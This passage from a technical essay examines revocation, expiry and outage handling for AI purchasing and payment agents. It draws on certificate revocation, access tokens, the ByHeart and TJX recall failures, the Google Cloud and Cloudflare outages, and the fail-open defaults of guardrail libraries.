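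Developers are trying to bring CRLite's data to Linux through a project called upki. *Try the upki preview for Ubuntu* (2026) describes a test version that fetches new data every two hours. The developers aimed to include upki by default in Ubuntu 26.10. One upki component lets a program set separate rules for missing data and for certificates that the data do not cover.

### Expiry as a cap on staleness

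In *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), Langley suggested replacing revocation with certificates that are valid for only a few days, which a CA could cancel by declining to renew them. The expiry date is inside the signed certificate, so a browser can check it without contacting anyone and reject the certificate after that date. An attacker therefore can't keep an expired certificate in use by blocking a revocation check.

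Let's Encrypt now offers certificates that last 160 hours, a little under seven days. They are optional, and Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* reports there is no plan to make them the default. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, says the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days, and that it will reduce the maximum lifetime to 45 days by February 2028.

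The industry is moving to shorter certificate lifetimes. CA/Browser Forum (2025) set out a plan to cut the maximum from 398 days to 47. According to Scott Helme, the limit is 200 days for certificates issued from 15 March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029.

The same ballot also reduced how long a CA can reuse an earlier check of who controls a domain when it issues a new certificate. If a CA can reuse a check for V days and the certificate lasts L days, a browser may rely on a check that is up to V + L days old. The maximum was 398 + 398 = 796 days under the old limits and will be 10 + 47 = 57 days under the final ones. This should help with domains that change hands, provided the CA notices the change when it checks again.

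Short certificate lifetimes make renewal more urgent. Let L be a certificate's lifetime and R the time between renewals. A site that renews on schedule always has between L − R and L left on its certificate. A thief who copies the current certificate and its key can use them for that remaining time, even if the CA refuses further renewals. If the CA's system goes down just before a renewal is due, the site has L − R before it becomes unreachable. The renewal intervals below are invented.

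| Lifetime, L | Renewal interval, R | Time a stolen copy keeps working | Issuer outage the site can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 60 days | 30 to 90 days | 30 days |
| 47 days | 30 days | 17 to 47 days | 17 days |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | 80 to 160 hours | 80 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes | 30 minutes |

The shortest time in the third column always equals the time in the fourth. If expiry is its only protection, a company that wants to survive a three-day outage of the issuer has to accept that a stolen copy may work for at least three days. Renewing more often makes the site more robust but does not shorten the longest exposure, L.

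Langley thought the trade was good because nobody would care if a CA went down for six hours. That is true of certificates that last several days. But renewal can also fail on the site's own side, for example after a firewall change, and then the site goes down for everyone when its certificate expires. A 160-hour certificate renewed every 80 hours needs about 110 renewals a year, which is only practical if software does them. The software can also stop working without anyone noticing, so the company needs an alarm that goes off well before expiry. De Wet reports in *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP* that Let's Encrypt recommends a monitoring service.

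APNIC doubts that cutting certificate lifetimes from 90 days to 45 achieves much, since attackers now finish within minutes or hours, and calls revocation "same-week service in a nanosecond world". This is a fair criticism of 45-day lifetimes as a defence against stolen keys, but less fair of expiry in general, because lifetimes can be much shorter where renewal is easy.

The manufacturer in the heater example could issue dealer credentials that last a week. The construction firm would then not need a revocation list for checks where a week's delay is acceptable. This does not work directly for sanctions, because governments do not issue certificates showing that someone is not sanctioned. But the firm can give its own "no match" results an expiry date, after which the guardrail has to screen the supplier again.

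### Access tokens for agents

An access token is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof that the holder may do certain things. When the construction firm connects its agent to an online marketplace, an identity service issues the agent a token, and the agent sends it with every order. In many systems, anyone with a copy of the token can use it. The firm may need to revoke the token if someone steals it, the agent misbehaves, or the employee who authorised the agent leaves.

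The methods for limiting the damage closely resemble those for web certificates. A short-lived token has a signature and an expiry time, and the marketplace can check both without contacting the issuer. With a live check, called introspection, the marketplace asks the issuer whether the token is still valid before it accepts an order. With pushed events, the issuer sends the marketplace a message when it revokes a token.

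Langley's argument against live checks mostly does not apply here. The browser's query went over a connection that the attacker might control, whereas the marketplace queries the issuer over its own connection. Someone who has stolen the agent's token has no obvious way to block that query. Failing open is therefore less of a problem for tokens than it was for certificates, though a thief could still exploit an outage, or try to cause one by flooding the issuer with requests. The issuer is still a single point of failure, and querying it for every order adds time.

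Systems can now use a common standard to push security events to each other. According to The Paypers, services that let people log in through another company previously received no security updates after the login, although sessions often lasted days or weeks. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which is responsible for a widely used login standard, announced three final specifications (OpenID Foundation, 2025). The Shared Signals Framework defines how systems deliver security events to each other, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to a session, and RISC covers changes to the security of an account. API Evangelist, a website about software interfaces, connects these specifications to tokens held by agents and describes them as more mature than most standards for agents' identities.

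The standards are final, but making products work together takes longer. Companies first tested their products against the final versions in October 2025, according to OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025). A separate profile is meant to narrow the options so that products from different companies are compatible. In September 2026 the working group decided to revise the profile and restart its review, according to OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

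*SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) describes event delivery as asynchronous, so a revocation does not have to wait for the agent's next order. But as with a copy of a sanctions list that no longer receives updates, a broken connection looks the same as a day without revocations. Regular test events would reveal a broken connection, much as planted names reveal a broken sanctions filter.

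An example with invented numbers shows how the methods compare. At 09:40, the identity service issues the agent a token, and a thief copies it from a log file. The firm discovers the theft and revokes the token at 10:00. On a normal day, a pushed event takes ten seconds to arrive. On a bad day, the identity service records the revocation but goes down before sending any event and stays down until 14:00. The firm's other agents hold similar tokens, and they renew one-hour tokens every 30 minutes.

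| Method | Thief can order after 10:00, normal day | Thief can order after 10:00, bad day | Other agents during the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day token, no further check | Almost 30 days | Almost 30 days | Keep working |
| 1-hour token, no further check | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | Stop after 30 to 60 minutes |
| 30-day token, live check that fails closed | No time | No time | Stop at once |
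| 30-day token, live check that fails open | No time | 4 hours | Keep working |
| 30-day token, pushed events | 10 seconds | 4 hours | Keep working |
| 1-hour token, pushed events | 10 seconds | 40 minutes | Stop after 30 to 60 minutes |

The table's figure for the live check assumes that the marketplace makes a fresh query for each order. If it stores answers for five minutes to save time, the thief can keep using the token for up to five minutes after it is revoked, even on a normal day. The result for pushed events on the bad day also assumes that the identity service sends the missed event when it recovers. If the event is lost for good, a 30-day token works for almost 30 days.

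Pushed events and short token lifetimes work well together. When everything works, the event ends a thief's access within seconds. If the event does not arrive, the token's expiry limits the damage. However, an outage longer than half an hour starts to block honest agents, which seems acceptable for most purchases. A firm that cannot accept this could use longer-lived tokens for catalogue searches and require a live check before the marketplace accepts an order, with the order refused if the check cannot be completed.

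The acceptable lifetime also depends on how fast the holder can act. In 40 minutes, a thief placing orders by hand might manage a few, while software placing one order a minute would manage 40, each up to the token's spending limit. In addition to a limited lifetime, a cap on the total value of orders per token would limit the money lost.

A valid token shows only who may order. Unlike a version-bound approval, it does not lapse when the facts behind a purchase change, so the marketplace would still accept it for an order from a supplier the government had sanctioned that morning. Revoking the token also does not cancel orders the marketplace has already accepted. If the thief ordered at 09:55 and the goods ship the next day, someone at the firm has to find and cancel the order.

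## Recalled products that stayed on sale

A recall also has to reach physical goods, which may be on a shelf, in a delivery van or in someone's home, whereas revoking a token only changes a computer record. Large American retailers have kept offering recalled products for days or weeks after receiving a correct notice, so a guardrail that reads the notices solves only part of the problem.

### From a recall notice to a blocked sale

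In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of goods such as toys, furniture and heaters, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees food recalls. Manufacturers start most recalls voluntarily. The usual steps are:

1. The manufacturer notifies the shops it supplied, and a public notice identifies the affected goods by brand, model, lot number or date of manufacture.
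2. Each retailer finds the matching products in its own catalogue, where every product has a stock keeping unit (SKU), an internal product code.
3. The retailer blocks the SKU, so that its tills and online shop refuse the sale.
4. Staff remove the product from shelves and storerooms and set aside later deliveries and customer returns.
5. Online marketplaces take down listings from other sellers, who may describe the same product differently.

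Software can enforce the block, but staff still have to clear the shelves. The block also usually can't separate recalled lots from unaffected ones, because an SKU or ordinary barcode normally covers every unit of a product. A retailer that wants to keep selling the unaffected lots has to leave the code unblocked and rely on staff to read the lot numbers.

The CPSC publishes its recalls through an API, a service that other programs can query. It intended the API to let online retailers and auction sites flag and remove recalled products automatically. But the API gives a product's UPC, the number in its barcode, only if the recall notice included one.

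The programmers' guide from CPSC (2018) uses a stroller recall as its example, and the fields for the model, the UPC and the manufacturer are all empty. The five model numbers and the dates of manufacture appear only in a paragraph of text. A guardrail that searched by UPC would presumably find nothing and report "no match", with no sign that the check had failed. A language model could pick the model numbers out of the paragraph, so an agent may be better at this step than older software.

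The guide also warns that a misspelled search field makes the service return every recall on record, more than 8,000 in 2018. The guide's sample program uses two fields, DateEnd and RecallFirm, that are not on its list of valid fields. With a misspelled field, a guardrail that treated any result as a match would block every order, and staff would soon notice. One that checked only the first record could let every order through.

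The FDA's data for food recalls are less suitable for stopping a sale. openFDA's *Food Enforcement Overview* says the data are updated weekly, and recalls appear once the FDA has classified them by how dangerous the product is. A company's public warning may come well before that, according to the FDA's *Enforcement Report New Features*. The FDA's *Enforcement Reports* page says the reports also include recalls that are "not yet classified", which should reduce the delay. But openFDA tells users not to rely on its data for public alerts or for following a recall's progress, because the FDA does not update a recall's status after classifying it. A guardrail for food purchases would therefore also need to check companies' own notices.

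### The ByHeart infant formula recall

ByHeart recalled some lots of its powdered infant formula on 8 November 2025, during an outbreak of infant botulism, an illness that can stop a baby breathing. On 11 November it extended the recall to all its formula. Walmart received written notice on both days, according to the FDA's warning letter *Walmart, Inc. MARCS-CMS 720400* (2025). By 10 December, the outbreak included 51 infants with suspected or confirmed botulism in 19 states.

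The FDA announced on 15 December that federal, state and local officials had checked shops more than 4,000 times and found recalled formula in more than 175 locations across 36 states. That is about 4 percent of the checks, although officials may have visited some shops more than once. The FDA also says that formula stayed on the shelves for over three weeks in one case, but that it has had no reports of any on sale since 26 November. These statements are hard to reconcile, because 26 November is only 18 days after the first recall.

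On 12 December the FDA sent warning letters to four chains. It blacked out the number of shops in each, but Food Safety News' *FDA warns retailers who failed to pull recalled ByHeart formula* (2025) gives the states and dates:

| Chain | States | When the formula was on shelves | FDA's call to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 21 | 12 to 26 November | 18 November |
| Target | 20 | "Well after" the recall, including 20 November | 19 November |
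| Albertsons | 11 | 12 to 19 November | 20 November |
| Kroger | 10 | 12 to 19 November | 19 November |

After the calls, the FDA emailed each company several times. It wrote that none had provided evidence of corrective action and gave them 15 working days to answer the letters.

*FDA accuses Walmart, Target, Kroger and Alberstons of botched botulism recalls* (Aleccia, 2025) reports that Walmart told the Associated Press it sold no ByHeart formula after blocking sales at its tills. This could be true even though inspectors found the formula on Walmart's shelves, because a till can block the sale of formula that staff have failed to remove. Albertsons said it had removed the formula and worked closely with suppliers and regulators.

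A block at the till can also fail. Target told the FDA that it had blocked the recalled items electronically, according to the Star Tribune, but a New Hampshire store sold a can on 16 November. An Arkansas store was advertising $2 off single-serve packs, in a promotion that ran from 16 to 22 November. Target had probably scheduled the discount before the recall and never cancelled it. The discount would have made an agent looking for the cheapest formula more likely to choose those packs.

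Shop staff at Walmart, Kroger and Albertsons gave officials similar explanations. Some had not heard about the recall, some had removed only part of the stock, and some had put out deliveries that arrived after the notice. In several cases, customers returned cans because of the recall and shops put them back on sale.

Other staff were unsure which lots the recall covered, although it had covered every lot since 11 November. They may still have been working from the notice of 8 November. A guardrail could make the same mistake if it recorded on 9 November that a lot was unaffected and reused that result on 12 November. An approval tied to one version of the recall would have lapsed when the recall was extended.

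Regulators were also slow. Steven Mandernach, who heads an association of food and drug officials, told the Associated Press that the FDA did not fully share its product lists with state and local officials until 14 November, six days after the first recall. In July 2026, during a second outbreak of infant botulism tied to powdered formula, the FDA warned the whole formula supply chain about its responsibilities (Beach, 2026, *FDA letter reinforces responsibilities of infant formula supply chain*).

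### What failed at TJX and Best Buy

Two earlier penalties involved electronic blocks that failed. TJX, which owns the discount chains T.J. Maxx and Marshalls, agreed in 2022 to pay $13 million for selling at least 1,205 units of 21 recalled products between 2014 and 2019. Best Buy, an electronics retailer, agreed in 2016 to pay $3.8 million for selling about 600 units of 16 recalled products between 2010 and 2015. The penalties were roughly $10,800 per unit for TJX and $6,300 for Best Buy. Neither company admitted the charges.

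At Best Buy, the CPSC's staff found three faults in the blocks, according to CPSC's *Best Buy Agrees to Pay $3.8 Million Civil Penalty* (2016):

- Best Buy sometimes failed to block a product's code permanently because its data wrongly showed that it had none in stock.
- It reactivated some blocked codes too early.
- In a few cases, someone overrode the block.

The stock error resembles the Okko case, in which the sanctions list was right but the ownership data were wrong. Best Buy knew about the recall but relied on inaccurate stock records to decide whether to block the code. Blocking it regardless of those records would have caused almost no inconvenience, since customers can't buy a product that is not in stock anyway.

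Best Buy continued to sell recalled products after telling the CPSC that it had taken steps to reduce the risk. CPSC chairman Kaye (2016) added in *Statement of Chairman Elliot F. Kaye on the Settlement Agreement* that sales continued until October 2015, although CPSC staff had told the company about their investigation.

TJX's main weakness was in what the CPSC calls reverse logistics, the handling of goods that come back from customers or shops. The CPSC's *Settlement Agreement* says that faults in this process and in TJX's compliance programme let recalled products go back on sale. In February 2019, TJX told the agency it was introducing periodic checks to confirm its SKU blocks worked. Between April and August that year, it still sold about 410 recalled infant sleepers and sleeper accessories, a third of the units in the case. The manufacturers and the CPSC had received 35 reports of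 infant deaths involving the two types of sleeper, though none of the reports named TJX as the seller.

TJX found many of these sales through an internal review and reported them. It now keeps its SKU blocks in place indefinitely, which prevents the early reactivation seen at Best Buy. It also has one product database for its chains, labels recalled goods, and stores them separately before disposal.

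But a till block only stops people from buying a product. In July 2021, a customer at a TJX store in Florida was hurt while trying to sit on a folding chair that TJX had recalled two months earlier.

### Where recalls differ from sanctions

American law treats the seller of a recalled product somewhat more leniently than British law treats a firm that pays a sanctioned company. A civil penalty requires the seller to have acted "knowingly", but the seller is treated as knowing anything a reasonable person would have found out with due care. The ban lists selling, distributing and importing recalled goods, but not buying them, so if the construction firm bought recalled heaters from an American shop for its own use, its main risk would be fire.

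Sanctions apply to a whole company, whereas a recall may apply only to units made in certain months. Most product pages give the model but not the lot or the date of manufacture, so an agent that sees only the page cannot tell whether it would receive a recalled unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of the heaters of one model are under recall. If the firm's forty heaters came from forty random lots, the chance of getting at least one recalled unit would be

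1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 98.5%.

If all forty heaters came from the same lot, the chance of getting any faulty ones would be only 10 percent, but if one was faulty, all of them would be. The agent cannot find out which case applies by checking the page again. It can hold the order and ask the supplier for the lot numbers, or it can choose another model. It should also have someone check the lot numbers on the boxes when the heaters arrive, because the supplier may ship different stock from what it described.

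The harm from a recalled product also continues after the sale. The firm can still prevent a fire if it checks the day after buying a dangerous heater, whereas a check the day after paying a sanctioned supplier only allows it to report the breach. Suppose each faulty heater has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fire on any day of use. Forty heaters running for a 90-day winter would cause an expected 0.36 fires. If the firm learned of the recall after one day and switched them off, the expected number would be 0.004.

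Later checks are also the only way to catch recalls issued after a purchase. Amazon customers bought about 1,310 baby walkers in February and March 2026 that were later recalled, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Recall Roundup*. The recall came on 6 August, according to Consumer Reports, so even a perfect check at the time of purchase would have found no recall.

A firm can rescreen its past purchases against new recalls, much as a bank rescreens its customers. To do this, the agent has to save the model, lot and serial numbers with each order, along with where the goods went. The CPSC's API helps because its records have fields for the remedy, such as a refund or replacement, and for how to contact the company. Late notice can be worth giving, as in July 2014, when the CPSC and Best Buy reannounced the recalls of ten products because Best Buy had sold them after the original announcements.

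### Recall checks in AI shopping

No reliable public evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows that AI shopping agents or their payment protocols check for recalls before a purchase. Companies may run such checks without publishing them. They mostly publish rules for merchants and formats for checkout messages.

OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated in September 2026, ban recalled products from ChatGPT's shopping features, including products under a stop-sale order or safety alert. The policies do not describe checking listings against a regulator's database. Best Buy and TJX sold recalled goods despite a ban, so a rule alone gives little assurance that recalled products will be kept out.

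The Universal Commerce Protocol is a format for checkout messages that Google uses for purchases through its AI search and Gemini. Its *Checkout Capability* includes a message telling the agent that the buyer must review and authorise the order. A merchant could in principle use this message to hold an order for a product that may have been recalled until a person decides, but Google's examples concern matters such as addresses, billing details and identity. Similarly, OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* asks developers to test for missing information, out-of-stock products and declined payments.

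For now, shoppers probably depend on merchants to block sales of recalled products. Under Google's system, the merchant remains the seller of record. OpenAI dropped checkout inside ChatGPT and moved purchases back to merchants' apps and websites, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) reported in June that customers still could not easily have an agent complete a purchase, and that liability for agents' actions was unsettled.

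Tests of chatbots' product advice give some reason for caution, though they did not concern official recalls. Morgan's *AI told us to buy these 8 products* reports that the free version of ChatGPT recommended a child car seat on which the British consumer group Which? had issued its own safety alert, although the seat had passed the legally required tests. *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*, a report by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, found that in October 2024 Meta's chatbot recommended a bassinet and a portable cot that had failed CHOICE's safety tests. Both companies disputed the results. Current models may do better, and the chatbots could not buy anything in either test.

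An agent can also keep a recall notice from reaching the people who use the product. A merchant that learns of a recall after the sale will usually write to the address on the order. If the agent gave a mailbox that nobody reads, the notice may never reach the building site where the heaters are used. The firm should have the agent forward any recall notice to the people using the product and keep reminding them until someone confirms that the heaters are switched off.

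## When the checking service is down: two cloud outages and the defaults of guardrail software

When a retailer's recall block fails, only that retailer sells the wrong goods, but cloud providers run checks for many companies, so a fault in one check can stop harmless business around the world. This happened at Google Cloud in June 2025 and at Cloudflare in November 2025. Both outages began in the checking software itself, unlike the AWS outage of October 2025, which removed a network address. Both companies then decided to let requests through if the same check failed again. A payment guardrail probably needs a different rule, but some software for building guardrails also lets actions proceed by default when a check fails.

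### Blank fields at Google Cloud

Programs use Google's cloud services by sending requests to an API. Before a service responds, a component called Service Control checks that the sender is authorised and within its quota, the amount of use Google allows. Each region has its own Service Control and policy database, but Google copies policy changes to all regions almost instantly.

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report, which describes these steps:

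1. On 29 May, Google added a new type of quota check to Service Control. It released the code region by region as a precaution, but no policy used the new check yet, so the faulty part never ran.
2. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, an update added a policy with blank fields to the databases.
3. Within seconds, the policy had reached every region.
4. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again.

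Releasing the code gradually gave little protection, because the data that triggered the fault went everywhere at once.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Google had built an off switch for the new check, and within 40 minutes the engineers had used it everywhere. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large us-central1 region, the restarting copies of Service Control all read the policy database at the same time and overloaded it, which delayed recovery there by about an hour.

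Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) collects Google's status updates. The main outage lasted three hours, from 10:49 am to 1:49 pm, and the last product recovered at 6:18 pm. Google listed more than 70 affected cloud products, along with Gmail, Google Drive and other office software. The outage did not affect servers that customers were already running, but it did affect Google's status page, so Google took about an hour to post its first public notice. Ventrata, whose online checkout depended on Google Cloud, warned that some payments might not be going through.

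Google promised to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check fails. Google Cloud's *Rate Limiting*, a guide for companies that manage their own services with the same system, explains why failing open suits quotas. Most customers never normally reach their limits, so refusing every request when the quota service is down would block many customers to stop a few. The guide tells companies to ignore certain server errors from the quota service and accept the request. Google also regularly sends a limited number of deliberate errors so that companies' software doesn't come to depend on the quota service always working.

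The construction firm could apply this last idea by regularly making the sanctions lookup fail for a test order and checking whether the guardrail holds the payment. Planted names test only whether the guardrail finds a match when the lookup works.

Google gives different advice for Service Control's other job, deciding whether a request is allowed. Google Cloud's *Method* recommends reusing each answer for 60 seconds, and for much longer if the server returns errors. Callers must not rely on getting the latest policy, because changes generally take about 60 seconds to spread. The service also has separate codes for "billing disabled" and "billing status unavailable", so the caller can tell a refusal from a failed lookup. Each reply includes the version of the configuration used to produce it. A sanctions check that returned "match", "no match" or "could not check", along with the list version,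 would make most silent failures visible and let the firm tie each approval to a version.

Google's incident report does not specify whether the authorisation check will also fail open. Failing open would be surprising, since a crash could then expose customers' data to strangers.

### An oversized file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management service scores how likely each request is to come from an automated program, and website owners can use the score to block bots. The scoring model uses the traits listed in a "feature file", which Cloudflare rebuilds every five minutes because bots change their tactics quickly.

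Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage of 18 November to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. After the change, the query that builds the feature file returned many features twice. The software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60, but the new file had more than 200. Cloudflare's newer traffic software crashed when it read the file.

Cloudflare was changing the database one part at a time, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which made the engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down as well. The engineers stopped producing new files and restored an old one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the trouble began, and everything was back to normal at 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) later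 put the period of significant failures at about two hours and ten minutes.

The same fault had different effects in different parts of the network:

| Part of Cloudflare | Response to the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newer traffic software | Returned an error page | Visitors could not reach sites that used the bot check |
| Older traffic software | Scored every request zero | Sites that blocked bots also turned away many real visitors |
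| Access, which controls logins to companies' applications | Refused most new logins | People who were already logged in could continue |
| Email Security | Worked without one source of reputation data | Email arrived, but spam detection was less accurate |

The older traffic software reported no error and gave each request a valid-looking score of zero. Some websites had rules that treated zero as the sign of a bot, so they mistook real visitors for bots. Websites that did not use the scores were unaffected. In a sanctions check, a missing value is more likely to cause the opposite mistake, a false "no match".

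During the outage, Access failed closed for new logins, which was probably the right choice for a service that keeps strangers out of company systems. But existing sessions continued on their earlier approvals, and changes to Access settings either failed or spread very slowly. An administrator trying to shut out a dismissed employee might therefore have had to wait while the employee stayed logged in.

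The outage also made repairs harder. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel to change their settings, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that was down. Cloudflare's own security systems blocked some engineers from the tools they needed. Cloudflare reports that it has since built backup access for 18 important services, and that more than 200 employees practised using it in April 2026. The construction firm's staff should likewise be able to open the queue of held payments when the checking service is down.

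Recovery caused more problems at both companies. At Google, the restarting programs overloaded a database. At Cloudflare, a backlog of login attempts and retries slowed the control panel for another 50 minutes after engineers restored the feature file. A guardrail that held 500 orders during an outage could similarly overload the sanctions service if it rechecked them all at once.

The usual remedy, which Google's software lacked, is randomised exponential backoff. After each failed attempt, a program waits for a random time up to a maximum that doubles with each failure. If the maximum is 2ⁿ seconds after the nth failure, it is 2 seconds after the first and about 17 minutes after the tenth. The randomness keeps the orders from all being retried at once. Long waits also extend the hold, so the firm should cap them.

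### The last good copy as a fallback

After a second outage in December 2025, Cloudflare planned for its systems to return to a known good state or pass traffic without a score when a file was corrupt. It also expected to let customers choose whether some services fail open or closed. In 2026 it reported that the work was complete. Its systems now use the last good configuration where possible, an approach it calls "fail stale". If none is available, each product fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none, and Bot Management fails open.

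This makes sense for traffic scoring because an old feature file still recognises most bots. By Cloudflare's account, falling back on safe defaults in November would at worst have left its bot detection without the latest fine-tuning. A website also cannot make visitors wait three hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site gets 100,000 requests during an outage and 20 percent come from bots. Failing closed turns away 80,000 requests from real people, many of whom will not come back. If the site fails open instead, it lets in 20,000 bot requests, which is a nuisance, but it can block the same bots once the check works again.

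Payments differ on both counts. If the construction firm's agents would have made 250 payments in those three hours, holding them all would delay each by at most three hours plus the time needed to clear the queue, and few suppliers would notice. If the payments are sent unchecked and one goes to a newly sanctioned company, the firm has committed a breach that it cannot undo by checking again later.

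An old sanctions list is also less useful than its overall accuracy suggests. If the government adds 20 names to a list of 10,000, yesterday's copy is still 99.8 percent complete but misses all 20 new names. Those names matter most, since nearly all the money at MidFirst moved within hours of the listing.

Old permissions carry a similar risk. In March 2020, Google's access system fell behind in processing changes to user groups and served outdated permissions worldwide for more than 13 hours, according to Google Cloud (2020). At one point the permissions data were up to nine hours old. Someone removed from a group would presumably have kept the group's access during that time. Permissions granted to people individually were unaffected.

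The last good copy of the list is much better than no copy, because it still catches every name that was already on it. If the supplier's name is on the old copy, the guardrail should stop the payment, since most listings last far longer than an outage. If the name is absent, the guardrail should accept that result only until the copy reaches a set age, and then hold payments until it gets a new copy.

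A guardrail also has to decide whether a new file is good, and a simple size limit could do harm here. Cloudflare's file was too long because it repeated valid entries, but a sanctions file might exceed a limit for a legitimate reason, such as a large batch of new designations. If the software rejected that file and kept using the old one without telling anyone, it would miss the new names when they mattered most. It should instead alert someone and hold payments to any supplier whose name appears in either the old file or the readable part of the new one.

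Both companies also decided to release data changes in stages, so that a bad file affects only part of the network before someone notices. For a sanctions list, every hour of testing adds an hour to the delay D before the guardrail acts on a new listing. The firm could instead apply new names immediately but only to hold payments, so that a wrong entry causes no more than a delay. Removals from the list can wait for a longer test. If a new file matches, say, 5 percent of all existing suppliers, the file is probably faulty and someone should look at it before the holds become refusals.

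### What guardrail software does when a check breaks

Developers often build guardrails with ready-made software, whose default settings determine what happens when a check crashes. OpenAI's Guardrails library checks the text going into and out of a model. According to its *Quickstart*, if a guardrail fails to run, the system continues by default and returns `tripwire_triggered=False`. A guardrail that runs properly and finds nothing wrong returns the same value, so an application that checks only this value cannot distinguish the two cases. The developer can set `raise_guardrail_errors=True` to get an error instead.

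Continuing may be acceptable for a chatbot whose language filter is down for a minute. But OpenAI's example of a failure is an invalid model name. A mistyped name would make the check fail on every request until somebody corrected it, and the application would keep reporting that it had found no problem. Starling's wrong setting similarly lasted for years.

The name of the default can also mislead. OpenAI calls continuing without the check "fail-safe" and stopping "fail-secure". Saltzer and Schroeder use "fail-safe defaults" to mean the opposite, that a system refuses access by default. A compliance manager who read "fail-safe mode" in a configuration document could easily conclude that payments would stop if the check were unavailable.

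Other packages handle the same situation differently:

| Software | If the check itself breaks | How to change this | What the application sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | The agent continues | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` stops it | `tripwire_triggered=False`, as after a clean check |
| Mend's guardrail library | The agent continues | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` stops it | `execution_failed=True` |
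| Pydantic's guardrails | The agent stops | The developer's own code can catch the error | An error |
| Arcjet's tool guard | With `on_guard_error` set to "deny", the tool does not run | `on_guard_error` | A structured refusal |

Mend's default is a little safer than OpenAI's because the result contains a warning. But the warning helps only if the developer writes code to look for it, and a developer who thought to do that would probably have changed the default too. For payments, Pydantic's behaviour is the better starting point because if the developer forgets to handle failed checks, the agent stops and someone reports the problem.

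OpenAI also makes the Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. OpenAI's guide, *Guardrails*, explains what happens when a check finds a problem but does not cover a check that crashes or never finishes. Arcjet, whose guard works inside this toolkit, warns developers not to raise an error from a tool guardrail, because the error can either stop the whole run or be suppressed by the toolkit's default error handler. Arcjet's guard instead returns an explicit refusal, which prevents the tool from running. A firm that uses the toolkit should test what happens when a check fails, for example by disconnecting the sanctions service and seeing whether a test payment goes out.

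The Agents SDK can also hold an action. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, as it stood in November 2026, describes how this works:

1. The developer marks a tool as needing approval.
2. When the model calls the tool, the toolkit pauses the run and returns its saved state.
3. The company's application approves or rejects the call, possibly much later.
4. The run continues from the saved state.

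The guide's sample code prints "Approval required" and then immediately approves the call. This keeps the example short, but if a developer copied it, the hold would release every payment without review, much as Payoneer's hold did during a backlog.

For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable". Developers have to build this rule themselves, because their applications do not inherit the automatic review in OpenAI's coding agent. During an outage, a purchasing agent could hold the payment instead of refusing it. In either case, the sanctions check should run after the approval, inside the payment tool, because the saved state may be hours or days old.

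### One payment through three guardrails

A check that works can still come too late. In the Agents SDK, an input guardrail examines the user's request, and by default it runs in parallel with the agent, which saves time. If the guardrail finds a problem, the toolkit stops the agent, but the Python edition of the guide, also called *Guardrails*, warns that the agent may already have "executed tools before being cancelled". If the developer sets `run_in_parallel=False`, the guardrail becomes blocking, so the agent cannot start until the check has finished. A third type, the tool guardrail, runs just before a particular tool does.

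Suppose an employee of the construction firm asks the agent to pay the heater supplier by instant transfer. The government has just sanctioned the supplier, and the firm's list is current. The sanctions service is busy, so the lookup takes three seconds. The model takes 1.2 seconds to call the payment tool, and the tool takes another 0.3 seconds to send the instruction to the bank. These times are invented.

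| Time | Parallel input guardrail | Blocking input guardrail | Guardrail on the payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The lookup and the model start | The lookup starts and the model waits | The model starts |
| 1.2 s | The model calls the payment tool | The model is waiting | The model calls the payment tool and the lookup starts |
| 1.5 s | The tool sends the instruction to the bank | The model is waiting | The tool is waiting |
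| 3.0 s | The lookup finds the match and the toolkit stops the agent | The lookup finds the match and the model never starts | The tool is waiting |
| 4.2 s | The money may already have arrived | No payment | The lookup finds the match and the tool never runs |

With the parallel guardrail, the tool sends the payment instruction to the bank at 1.5 seconds, and stopping the agent at 3.0 seconds does not recall it. A parallel guardrail can prevent the payment only if c, the time the check takes, is less than s, the time until the tool sends the instruction.

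This makes the fault hard to find in testing. If the sanctions service normally answers in 0.2 seconds, the check finishes before the payment goes out every time, and the guardrail looks reliable. When the service slows down, as it might on a day with many new designations, some payments go out before the check finishes. If the service hangs, the check never finishes and every payment goes out. A parallel guardrail therefore fails open whenever the check is too slow, even if the developer has configured it to stop on errors, because a slow check is not an error. The browsers that loaded a page when a revocation query went unanswered failed in a similar way.

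Vstorm's add-on for Pydantic's agent toolkit has the same default as OpenAI's software, running checks alongside the model unless the developer chooses otherwise. This is reasonable for a chatbot, since the application can discard an answer that the user has not seen yet. If a check takes three seconds and the model four, running them together saves three seconds on every answer.

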